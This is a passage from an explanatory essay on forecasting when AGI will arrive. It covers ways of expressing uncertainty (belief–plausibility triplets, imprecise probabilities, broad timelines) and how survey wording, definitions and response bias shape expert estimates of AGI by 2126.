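Hickman and the critics agree more about the need for reasons than about the value of numbers. Hickman thinks the exact spread of the forecasts matters less to a government than knowing which events would be warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor say in AI as Normal Technology that a forecast should come with a clear account of its method and evidence, but they don't want forecasters to stop publishing. They praise the extinction tournament for providing such an account, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers.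 By that standard, Davidson's estimate can contribute to a public debate about AGI, because a reader who disagrees with its reference classes or start date can change them and work out a different answer, which isn't possible with a survey median.

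## Ways to state ignorance without a single number

Two people can both give AGI an 80 percent chance by 2126 even if one has studied the question for years and the other has hardly thought about it. The percentage doesn't show how good the estimate is, which Knight's business owner also judged. Some researchers would report more numbers alongside the percentage, and some would replace it with a range. Others would keep ordinary probabilities but spread them over many more dates.

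### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes one way to add numbers. It is about AI catastrophes, but the method works for any uncertain event.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the "belief" in a star is 1/6. At least two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you could say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

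Lohn represents this state of knowledge with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty for, certainty against and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is 1 minus the second.

An ordinary probability of 80 percent for a claim implies 20 percent against it, but evidence can partly support a claim without supporting its opposite at all. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If the witness is unreliable, we learn nothing from the accusation, so it gives 80 percent support to Mustard's guilt and none to his innocence. Evidence about AGI is often similar. Someone might think there is a 40 percent chance that METR's trend is a good guide to AGI, and that if it is, AGI will arrive by 2126. The other 60 percent is the chance that the trend is a poor guide, which isn't evidence against AGI.

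The triplets in this table are illustrations for AGI by 2126, not anyone's forecast. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the certainty for an event by the total certainty for and against it.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability (Lohn's formula) | Probability if ignorance splits evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.8, 0.2, 0] | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| [0.4, 0.1, 0.5] | 0.4 | 0.9 | 80% | 65% |
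| [0.04, 0.01, 0.95] | 0.04 | 0.99 | 80% | 52% |

A forecaster who gives the triplet [0.8, 0.2, 0] claims to have all the relevant evidence. One who gives [0.4, 0.1, 0.5] admits to lacking half of it, and finds AGI less well supported but harder to rule out. If both report only "80 percent", readers can't see this difference.

The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula, which leaves out ignorance completely. Someone who knows almost nothing still gets 80 percent because the little evidence they have happens to favour AGI. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 52 percent, which seems more sensible for someone who knows so little. It would also change the answer for the die from 33 to 42 percent. The triplet doesn't determine the probability, so a forecaster who gives both should say how they got from one to the other.

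The difference between ignorance and disbelief also matters when combining experts' forecasts. Lohn supposes that two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent, because each adds evidence for it and neither has any against it. But if they are 85 and 80 percent certain that there will be no catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives only 4 percent. The rule multiplies the experts' figures where they agree, which gives 0.03 for a catastrophe and 0.68 against, then scales these up to total 1.

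Forecasters of AGI are rarely independent, since they read the same papers and look at the same charts. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of average that would give these two a combined estimate of about 17 percent if neither admitted any ignorance.

Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts disagree, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one forecaster is 99 percent certain that AGI will arrive before 2050 and gives a 1 percent chance to its arriving between 2100 and 2126. Another is 99 percent certain that it won't arrive by 2126, and also gives 1 percent to its arriving between 2100 and 2126. That period is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule makes it certain, even though both consider it very unlikely. An alternative, Yager's rule, treats conflict as ignorance, and here the result would be almost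 total ignorance.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Experts may even be worse at estimating them than at estimating probabilities, because they have had less practice. But Lohn also advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event. This advice doesn't depend on any rule for combining forecasts.

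The extra questions could show where a disagreement lies. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave extinction from AI a 0.1 percent chance and a group of worried forecasters gave it 25 percent. In principle, both groups could have the same belief in extinction, 0.05 percent, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the case against it. Nobody asked the real groups these questions, but Lohn thinks they probably differed about the case for extinction too.

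### Ranges of probability

Many philosophers think weak evidence calls for a range, such as 10 to 80 percent, which they call an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person who holds such a range to a committee. Each member has a precise probability that fits the evidence, and the person believes only what all the members agree on.

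The philosopher James Joyce defends ranges because he thinks belief should reflect how much evidence there is as well as which way it points. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another might be biased but has never been tossed. A person with precise probabilities will probably give heads a 50 percent chance for both. Joyce would give 50 percent for the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 100 percent for the other. In his view, even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power should not have a precise probability when the evidence doesn't support one.

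People who prefer single numbers reply that forecasters can show how much evidence they have by saying what would change their minds. If the next toss of each coin lands heads, the probability of heads hardly changes for the tested coin, but Laplace's rule raises it from 50 percent to 67 for the untested one. Similarly, "60 percent, but 30 if progress stalls for a decade" is more informative than "60 percent", and it still uses only ordinary probabilities. According to the encyclopedia, this doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin.

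The best-known argument against ranges is in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010). Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even in cases that seem to favour a range, because nobody can explain how a person with a range should act. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

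In Elga's argument, a person is offered two bets, one right after the other. The person knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing in between. The bets can be about anything, and here they are about AGI.

| | AGI by 2126 | No AGI by 2126 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Refusing both bets is foolish, because accepting both guarantees $5. Someone with a precise probability *p* will never refuse both. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, so it is a good bet if *p* is below 60 percent. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars on average, so it is a good bet if *p* is above 40 percent. Every probability is below 60 percent or above 40 percent, so at least one of the bets is always good.

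For someone whose probability ranges from 10 to 80 percent, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. It seems reasonable for them to refuse either bet on its own, but then nothing stops them from refusing both.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. The person could bet according to the midpoint of their range, but then a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives would be worth exactly $45 to them, which is as precise as the single probability they wanted to avoid. Refusing Bet A could narrow their range to 60 to 80 percent, but then they would have changed their mind about AGI without learning anything about it. They could also plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. But when they decide on Bet B, it offers the same money as it would if Bet A had never existed, so Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only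 about money to treat it differently.

Critics including Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, found that Elga had missed a rule that works. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains it using a person who thinks ahead and judges each option by its worst average result across the range. If they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone could be worth −$5. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, because its worst value is −$7.50. They can foresee this, so they are choosing between $5 and nothing, and they accept both bets.

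Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but noted that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Mahtani argues that the reply also fails because it assumes that people can predict their own choices, and people with ranges bet too erratically for that. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reject Elga's assumptions as too strong and argue that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

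The dispute is unresolved, but the two bets illustrate a practical danger. Suppose a government puts the probability of AGI by 2126 at 10 to 80 percent. It rejects a retraining scheme that pays off only if AGI arrives and a university expansion that pays off only if AGI doesn't arrive, because either one might not pay off. If the payoffs are like Elga's, doing both would have guaranteed a gain. A government that plans with a range should therefore compare whole packages of measures instead of judging each measure separately.

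Ranges can also make it hard to learn. If some evidence is eight times as likely when AGI is coming as when it isn't, it would raise a range of 1 to 99 percent to about 7 to 99.9 percent. But it would leave a range of 0 to 100 percent unchanged, because no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 100 percent. Someone who expresses total ignorance about AGI this way can't learn anything from progress toward it, so a useful range has to exclude some probabilities from the start.

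Evidence can even make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend knows whether some claim is true, and you have no idea. The friend paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. You toss the coin and it lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your probability of heads was exactly 50 percent. Now you know the coin landed heads only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads ranges from 0 to 100 percent. The denial landing face up would have had the same effect, so you knew before the toss that seeing the result would leave you less sure. Defenders of ranges reply that each probability function in the set has been updated correctly on the evidence.

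It is also unclear where a range should end. Anyone who can't justify 45 percent instead of 46 will find it just as hard to justify a range of 10 to 80 percent instead of 11 to 79. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) treats imprecise credences as a case of vagueness and argues that this also avoids Elga's objection. A vague credence would be like the word "tall", which is useful even though no exact height separates tall people from the rest.

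### Possibilities nobody has listed

Even a range assumes that the forecaster knows what the possibilities are. Philosophers use the term "unawareness" for cases where people can't list them all. A forecaster can give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something they haven't thought of, but that probability is hard to update. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI could come from larger language models, brain emulation or something else, and then language models stop improving. That is evidence against the first route, but the forecaster can't say how likely the stall was if the answer is "something else", because no predictions follow from that hypothesis.

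Like Popper's argument, unawareness is less of a problem for a forecast of whether AGI will arrive, because that forecast doesn't have to specify how it will happen. Unawareness matters more for forecasts that add up the probabilities of particular routes, and for forecasts of AGI's effects.

Some people go further and argue that unawareness leaves nobody with an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum post from July 2026, rejects this conclusion because the argument relies on imprecise probabilities, which it considers irrational, following Elga. Elga's argument is disputed, so *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* may have a better reply, which is that we can be surer that starting a nuclear war would be a bad idea than that every premise of the argument from unawareness is true.

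Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example of unawareness in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Someone 200 years ago who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would probably never have thought of computer science, which Ngo considers the right answer. They could still have lowered their probability for physics to allow for sciences that didn't exist yet.

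Ngo adds that a question may turn out to be the wrong one. Someone who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in 1,000 years probably wasn't thinking of a future in which all humans are digital, and it isn't clear whether that would count as extinction. A machine in 2126 might likewise be so unlike a person that nobody could say whether it was AGI. Ngo therefore suggests answers of the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", which closely resemble Lohn's triplets.

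Ngo says people often round such an answer to "X% true" and count everything else as false. A forecaster with the triplet [0.4, 0.1, 0.5] would then say that AGI has a 40 percent chance, as though ignorance were evidence against it. An enthusiast could just as easily count the 0.5 for ignorance as true and say 90 percent. Ngo calls the habit unprincipled because the result depends on which side people think has the burden of proof.

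Ngo's main concern is that people misunderstand one another's numbers. Some report what their own reasoning implies, while others first adjust for gaps in it that they can't identify. Someone in the second group might give humans a 10 to 30 percent chance of ever cooperating with aliens, even if they can't imagine it happening. When people from the two groups talk, one says "90 percent", the other answers that nobody can know such a thing, and they end up arguing about forecasting instead of AI. Ngo advises people to describe their reasoning ("I see few remaining obstacles") and to say whether they have adjusted their numbers for unknown gaps.

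The size of that allowance can change an estimate a lot. Suppose an enthusiast's reasoning gives AGI by 2126 a 95 percent chance and a sceptic's gives it 2 percent. Each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that their reasoning is badly flawed, in which case they would fall back on Davidson's 21 percent. The enthusiast's overall figure is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 21, or about 65 percent, and the sceptic's is about 10 percent. Ngo would base the size of the allowance on how long someone has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have come true.

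One reader of Ngo's post doubted that the trouble was only miscommunication, since people also disagree about how to reason about new technologies. Another pointed out that doubting one's own reasoning is reassuring only if the view one falls back on is reassuring too. The effect of doubt on estimates of AGI's arrival also depends on the fallback, and it lowered the enthusiast's figure but raised the sceptic's.

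A third reader suggested that forecasters should name the circumstances in which their reasoning would fail. Ngo answered that the deepest uncertainty is whether today's concepts will turn out to be meaningful at all, and nobody can list the ways they might not. That is a fair answer, but forecasters who name the failures they can foresee give other people something to check, which a vague allowance for the unknown does not.

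### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord uses ordinary probabilities but objects to reducing them to a single date. His essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) is about "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80 percent chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years.

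Ord argues for such a wide spread partly because well-informed people disagree. If two experts are equally good, each has about an even chance of being nearer the truth, so neither should be confident that the other is wrong. But if the experts mean different things by AGI, a forecaster who widens the spread to cover both of their dates may be treating a difference in definitions as uncertainty about the world.

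Ord also points out that experts are often less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI to advance very quickly. According to Ord, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27 percent chance of this happening by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Reporting this forecast as "four years" would lead most people to expect AGI in three to five years.

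A single date is also a poor basis for planning. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with a 28 percent chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. By this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord wants governments to prepare for an early arrival and also support slower work, such as founding research fields, which could be very valuable if AGI takes decades.

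A forecaster can be unsure when transformative AI will arrive and still be fairly confident that it will arrive within a century. Ord's interval leaves a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 100 years, which implies about a 90 percent chance by 2126. A government minister might summarize this forecast as "no idea when", which Ord thinks is better than naming a single year, but "no idea whether" would be an inaccurate summary.

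Ord's approach doesn't satisfy people who reject precise probabilities altogether, because a broad curve still gives an exact probability for every year. Lohn objects that such curves impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. The curve is still useful, because planners can read off the chance of AGI in any period and others can criticise the curve.

### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, found that forecasts became consistently less accurate when rounded into groups as coarse as common verbal phrases, including those that American intelligence analysts use. The study used 888,328 forecasts from the kind of geopolitical tournament that Tetlock ran. Critics often say that a figure such as 37 percent is falsely precise and that "unlikely" would be more honest, but the finer differences between the numbers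 in these forecasts contained real information.

This is good evidence against the idea that exact percentages about politics are always meaningless. But the tournament's questions had to resolve soon enough for the researchers to score them, usually within months, and forecasters got feedback along the way. Nobody has shown that the difference between 37 and 40 percent means anything in a forecast for 2126. Ranges would be even harder to test this way. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) explains that this is because no scoring rule for ranges has a property that forecasting tournaments rely on.

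How far to round an AGI estimate depends on the method that produced it and the decision it will inform. Davidson's starting point of 21 percent could reasonably have been 9 or 37, so rounding it to 20 loses very little. But "unlikely" on the intelligence analysts' scale covers 20 to 45 percent, which is too wide a range for some decisions. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of damage if AGI arrives is worth buying at 45 percent but not at 20, so a government told only "unlikely" would not know whether to buy it.

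## What experts answer, and how much the wording changes it

A survey that asks experts about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can get a predicted date seventy years later, a far larger change than rounding a forecast from 37 to 40 percent. Anyone who quotes an expert forecast of AGI therefore needs to know exactly what question the experts were answering.

### The expert panel's answer

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in which year they would expect this if it happens. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which answers monthly surveys and includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

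The question used the institute's strict definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals, as they performed in 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that excelled at everything except psychotherapy would not qualify. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a different definition in a footnote, a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version demands more skill, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation.

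The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80 percent. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent (0.80 × 0.50), not the 50 percent a reader might assume, because the 2050 date covers only the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100.

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
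|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057 on these figures. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panel's question also leaves out the last 26 years of the coming century. In the table, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves in roughly 35 years, from 40 percent in 2065 to 20 percent in 2099. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 12 percent in 2126, and the chance of AGI would be about 88 percent. The extra years would add less if much of the remaining 20 percent reflects the possibility that nobody can build AGI at all. The panel's forecast for the whole century would therefore probably be between 80 and 88 percent.

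### Whether the century figure is steadier

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 1 percent chance by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. In 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave it 80 percent before 2100 and, by the same multiplication, about 40 percent by 2047. The end-of-century estimate rose by about five percentage points, while the mid-century estimate roughly doubled.

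Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about when AGI will arrive much more than about whether it will. Their estimate for 2100 had less room to rise, because it started at 75 percent and the mid-century estimate started at 20, but this explains only part of the difference. The odds of AGI by 2100 rose by about a third, from about 3:1 to 4:1. The odds of AGI by mid-century rose from about 1:4 to 2:3, to more than two and a half times their earlier level.

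However, the tournament's forecasters had to predict whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, while the panelists had to predict a majority vote on a detailed definition. If one judge is easier to satisfy, AGI will seem to arrive sooner under that judge, and this would also affect the mid-century figure more than the one for 2100. The comparison therefore can't fully separate a change in opinion from the effect of asking a different question.

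Questions that researchers repeat word for word are better evidence. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Those changes are noticeable for nine months, although 74 percent of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

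Grace and colleagues have also asked AI researchers almost identical questions in successive surveys. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions of AGI, though by very different amounts, and they consider the direction more reliable than any particular date.

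That the century figure has stayed steady is only weak evidence that it is right. Near-term forecasts have moved partly because AI progressed faster than they predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress even more than AI experts had. Events between 2022 and 2026 could not have tested the forecast of 75 percent by 2100 in the same way.

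### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It produced the two dates that are hardest to reconcile. It gave an even chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047, but an even chance of full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, only by 2116.

The survey team sent 1,714 people the HLMI question and 774 the full automation question. Because it chose at random who got which question, a difference in who answered is very unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Many of the researchers who gave an early date for HLMI would presumably have given a much later one if asked about full automation.

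No respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But a person who adopted both survey averages as their own beliefs and treated the two milestones as the same event would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens.

*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* says the two dates make no sense together, and suggests respondents may have read "task" as something self-contained. Marking an essay and planning a lesson are tasks in this sense, but noticing that a pupil has stopped talking to friends may not be, even though it is part of a teacher's job. Respondents who read the word this way would expect machines to do every task long before they could replace a teacher.

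The two questions also differed in context. Before the full-automation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common kind of answer, from 91 people, was computing or mathematical work. The HLMI question also covers the hardest work, but nothing prompted respondents to picture it. It also included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, which the full-automation question lacked.

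Some respondents may have thought that full automation means machines actually replacing workers, although the survey told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues, though specialists, make this mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring "economic deployment".

Nobody knows whether 2047 or 2116 is the better estimate. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of real obstacles, which would make 2116 the more considered answer, or it may make them dwell on one difficult job, in which case 2047 may be better. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) suggests combining the answers to both questions. The combined even-chance date must fall between the two and depends on how much weight each question gets.

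In 2026 the panel gave AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2057, ten years later than the even-chance date for HLMI, even though the panelists had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The panel's definition of AGI is also easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, though it sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional. The panel has more people from outside AI research, and its members had to allow for wars, regulation and the time it takes to sell a product and convince a majority. Those differences could explain the gap, but nobody has tested them separately.

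### Naming the year or naming the probability

Wording also matters when the milestone stays the same. Half of the respondents in 2023 named the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The even-chance date for HLMI was 2040 among those who named years and 2057 among those who gave probabilities.

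Earlier surveys found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate and give both equal weight. One possible explanation is that asking for the year by which a milestone has a 90 percent chance of being reached suggests that it will be reached, while asking for its chance within ten years draws attention to how short that time is.

The team then has to turn each person's three answers into a full forecast, which it does by fitting a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves in which the probability of arrival *t* years from now is proportional to

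*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/θ),

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't match all three answers.

A researcher might give HLMI a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 50 percent within 30 and 90 percent within 100. A gamma curve with *k* = 2 comes close to the first two answers but puts the chance within a century at about 98 percent. One with *k* = 1 matches the last two but puts the chance within ten years at 21 percent, about twice the researcher's answer. The fitted curve is therefore a compromise between the three answers. Every gamma curve also rises towards 100 percent over time, so none can represent the view that there is a 30 percent chance nobody will ever build HLMI.

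Next, the team averages everyone's curves. If five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90, 80, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the mean is 46 percent and the median is 30. Adamczewski found that switching from the mean to the median changes the survey's results a lot, while using more flexible curves hardly changes them.

Either kind of average also hides how much researchers disagree, and they may not realise how much they do. Individual forecasts for HLMI varied widely, but when the survey team asked 671 respondents how far their views on its timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot".

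For the century question, the choice between naming years and naming probabilities matters less than the choice between tasks and occupations. A simplified calculation shows why. If the chance of reaching a milestone were the same every year, the even-chance dates from the 2023 survey would imply these probabilities:

| What respondents did | Years to an even chance | Chance by 2126 |
|---|---|---|
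| Named years for HLMI | 17 | 98% |
| Named probabilities for HLMI | 34 | 88% |
| Answered about full automation | 93 | 54% |

The two HLMI figures are probably too high, because the real averages include people who expect a very long wait, which flattens the curve in later decades. Still, the chance by 2126 falls by only about ten percentage points when the wait doubles from 17 years to 34, but by more than thirty when the question is about occupations.

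Wording can affect very small probabilities far more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. For people who answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An error of that size isn't possible for a forecast near 80 percent, but it could affect a sceptic who puts AGI "below 1 percent" without having considered whether that means 1 in 200 or 1 in a million.

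### Who answers

AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take part in 2023, and about 15 percent did. If those who didn't respond have very different views, the survey's averages could be far from those of the field.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such a large bias is unlikely. The survey's response rate was normal for its size, and a larger survey of AI researchers got only 4 percent. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few left because they disliked the questions. AI Impacts also paid participants and kept the invitation vague.

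This evidence is more convincing for the survey's questions about danger than for those about dates. The invitation didn't mention the risk of extinction, so few people could have joined or declined because of it. But it described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which may appeal more to researchers who expect a lot of progress than to those who expect little or think forecasting it is pointless. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, but doubts that the true share is that high.

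The biases that AI Impacts could measure are small, and one of them makes the average forecast later. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If they make up a third of the researchers invited, they would be 28 percent of those who answered. Correcting for this would make the average date about half a year earlier, a small change compared with the 17-year effect of naming probabilities instead of years.

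### What people will say about AGI

The expert panel's question has a different weakness, because panelists are predicting a vote. Critics first raised this problem about another question, from the panel's 2025 survey. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

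A predicted share of a vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who predicts that 30 percent of colleagues will choose "slow" would answer 30 whether they were certain of that prediction or thought it barely more likely than not. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report in December 2025.

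The AGI question avoids this mistake because it concerns the chance that a majority will agree, which is an ordinary probability. But a majority could fail to recognise AGI, or could announce it too soon. Let *p* be the probability that AGI will exist before 2100, *a* the chance that a majority agrees if it does, and *b* the chance that a majority agrees if it doesn't. The panelist's answer should then be

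*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Different views of the panel's judgement therefore imply very different beliefs about AGI, even for people who all answer 80 percent.

| Majority agrees if AGI exists (*a*) | Majority agrees if it doesn't (*b*) | Implied chance of AGI (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 94% |
| 95% | 10% | 82% |
| 95% | 40% | 73% |

The institute didn't publish what panelists thought about *a* and *b*. A vote in the 2090s would also depend on people who mostly haven't been born yet. Defenders of the method answer that a vote at least gives the institute a result to score forecasts against, which nobody would have if the question were whether AGI "really" exists.

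Even a vote works only if people interpret the description in roughly the same way, and readers disagreed about how advanced the "slow" version of 2030 was. In that version, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. One critic said this was already close to AGI, and objected that panelists who expected less progress had no suitable option. A co-author of the report replied that panelists could choose whichever description came closest, and that some people thought AI had already reached the "slow" level.

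### The claim that AGI is already here

Answers also depend on how "AGI" is defined. In September 2026, Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, without defining the term. The panel's median expert, working from a written definition, had recently given it about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039, though Huang and the panelists could see roughly the same products.

The best argument for the claim is that many definitions set a standard for machines that no human meets. A good lawyer can't also outperform 90th-percentile engineers, accountants and translators, but we still consider the lawyer generally intelligent. The panel's definition describes the combined skills of a workforce. If general intelligence only requires handling a wide range of unfamiliar problems reasonably well, as a person does, then the language models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called general in 2023 arguably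 qualify, and the case is stronger for the systems of late 2026.

Critics answer that the lawyer's intelligence is general because the lawyer can learn. The lawyer could have trained as an engineer, and would remember next year what went wrong on this year's projects. The critics have in mind failures like GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories. On this view, a system that can't improve in a job as an apprentice does lacks the most important part of general intelligence, even if it knows a great deal about every profession.

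Much of this dispute is about which human abilities the word should cover, and more testing won't settle that. One could check whether the two sides disagree about anything else by asking each to predict whether a particular system could do a named job for a year with no more help than a new employee gets. If their predictions match, they disagree only about the word. Otherwise they also disagree about what the system can do, and an employer could find out who is right.

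Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI's future. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion even though they meant the same thing by the term.

### Forecasts that nobody can settle

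The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how Benaich will grade the prediction. Depending on the definition, it could be true already or still be false in 2100. Benaich grades each year's predictions and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them come true, but that rule can't be applied to the AGI prediction, which states no conditions.

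A probability for AGI without a definition has the same problem, because it combines uncertainty about what machines will be able to do with uncertainty about what people will call AGI. A forecaster might see a 20 percent chance that the judge of the question will accept breadth alone, which today's systems already have. The forecaster might also see a 50 percent chance that the judge will use a standard like the panel's, which machines have a 40 percent chance of meeting by 2050, and a 30 percent chance that the standard will cover every occupation, including physical ones, which machines have a 15 percent chance of meeting by then. The overall probability of a "yes" by 2050 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.15, or about 45 percent.

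The forecaster gives that number sincerely, and it would be a sensible price for a bet. But it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a forecast of what machines will be able to do, since almost half of it comes from the chance that the judge will accept a system that exists today. Another forecaster might also say 45 percent while being certain of the definition and unsure only about the technology. To avoid misleading readers, the first forecaster has to give a separate probability for each definition: 100, 40 and 15 percent.

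A precise definition still leaves borderline cases, such as a machine that meets the panel's standard in all occupations except one, or a machine that a government uses in secret and never sells. Forecasters can say in advance whether they would count these. If they can't decide, they can give one probability that includes such cases and one that excludes them, and the difference will show how much of their uncertainty comes from the wording.

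## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Some forecasts were wrong under any definition. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. One famous failure is poor evidence about forecasters in general, though people who distrust forecasts of AGI often quote Simon. A fairer test is whether forecasters do better than a forecast that needs no knowledge of AI, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".

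### Early predictions

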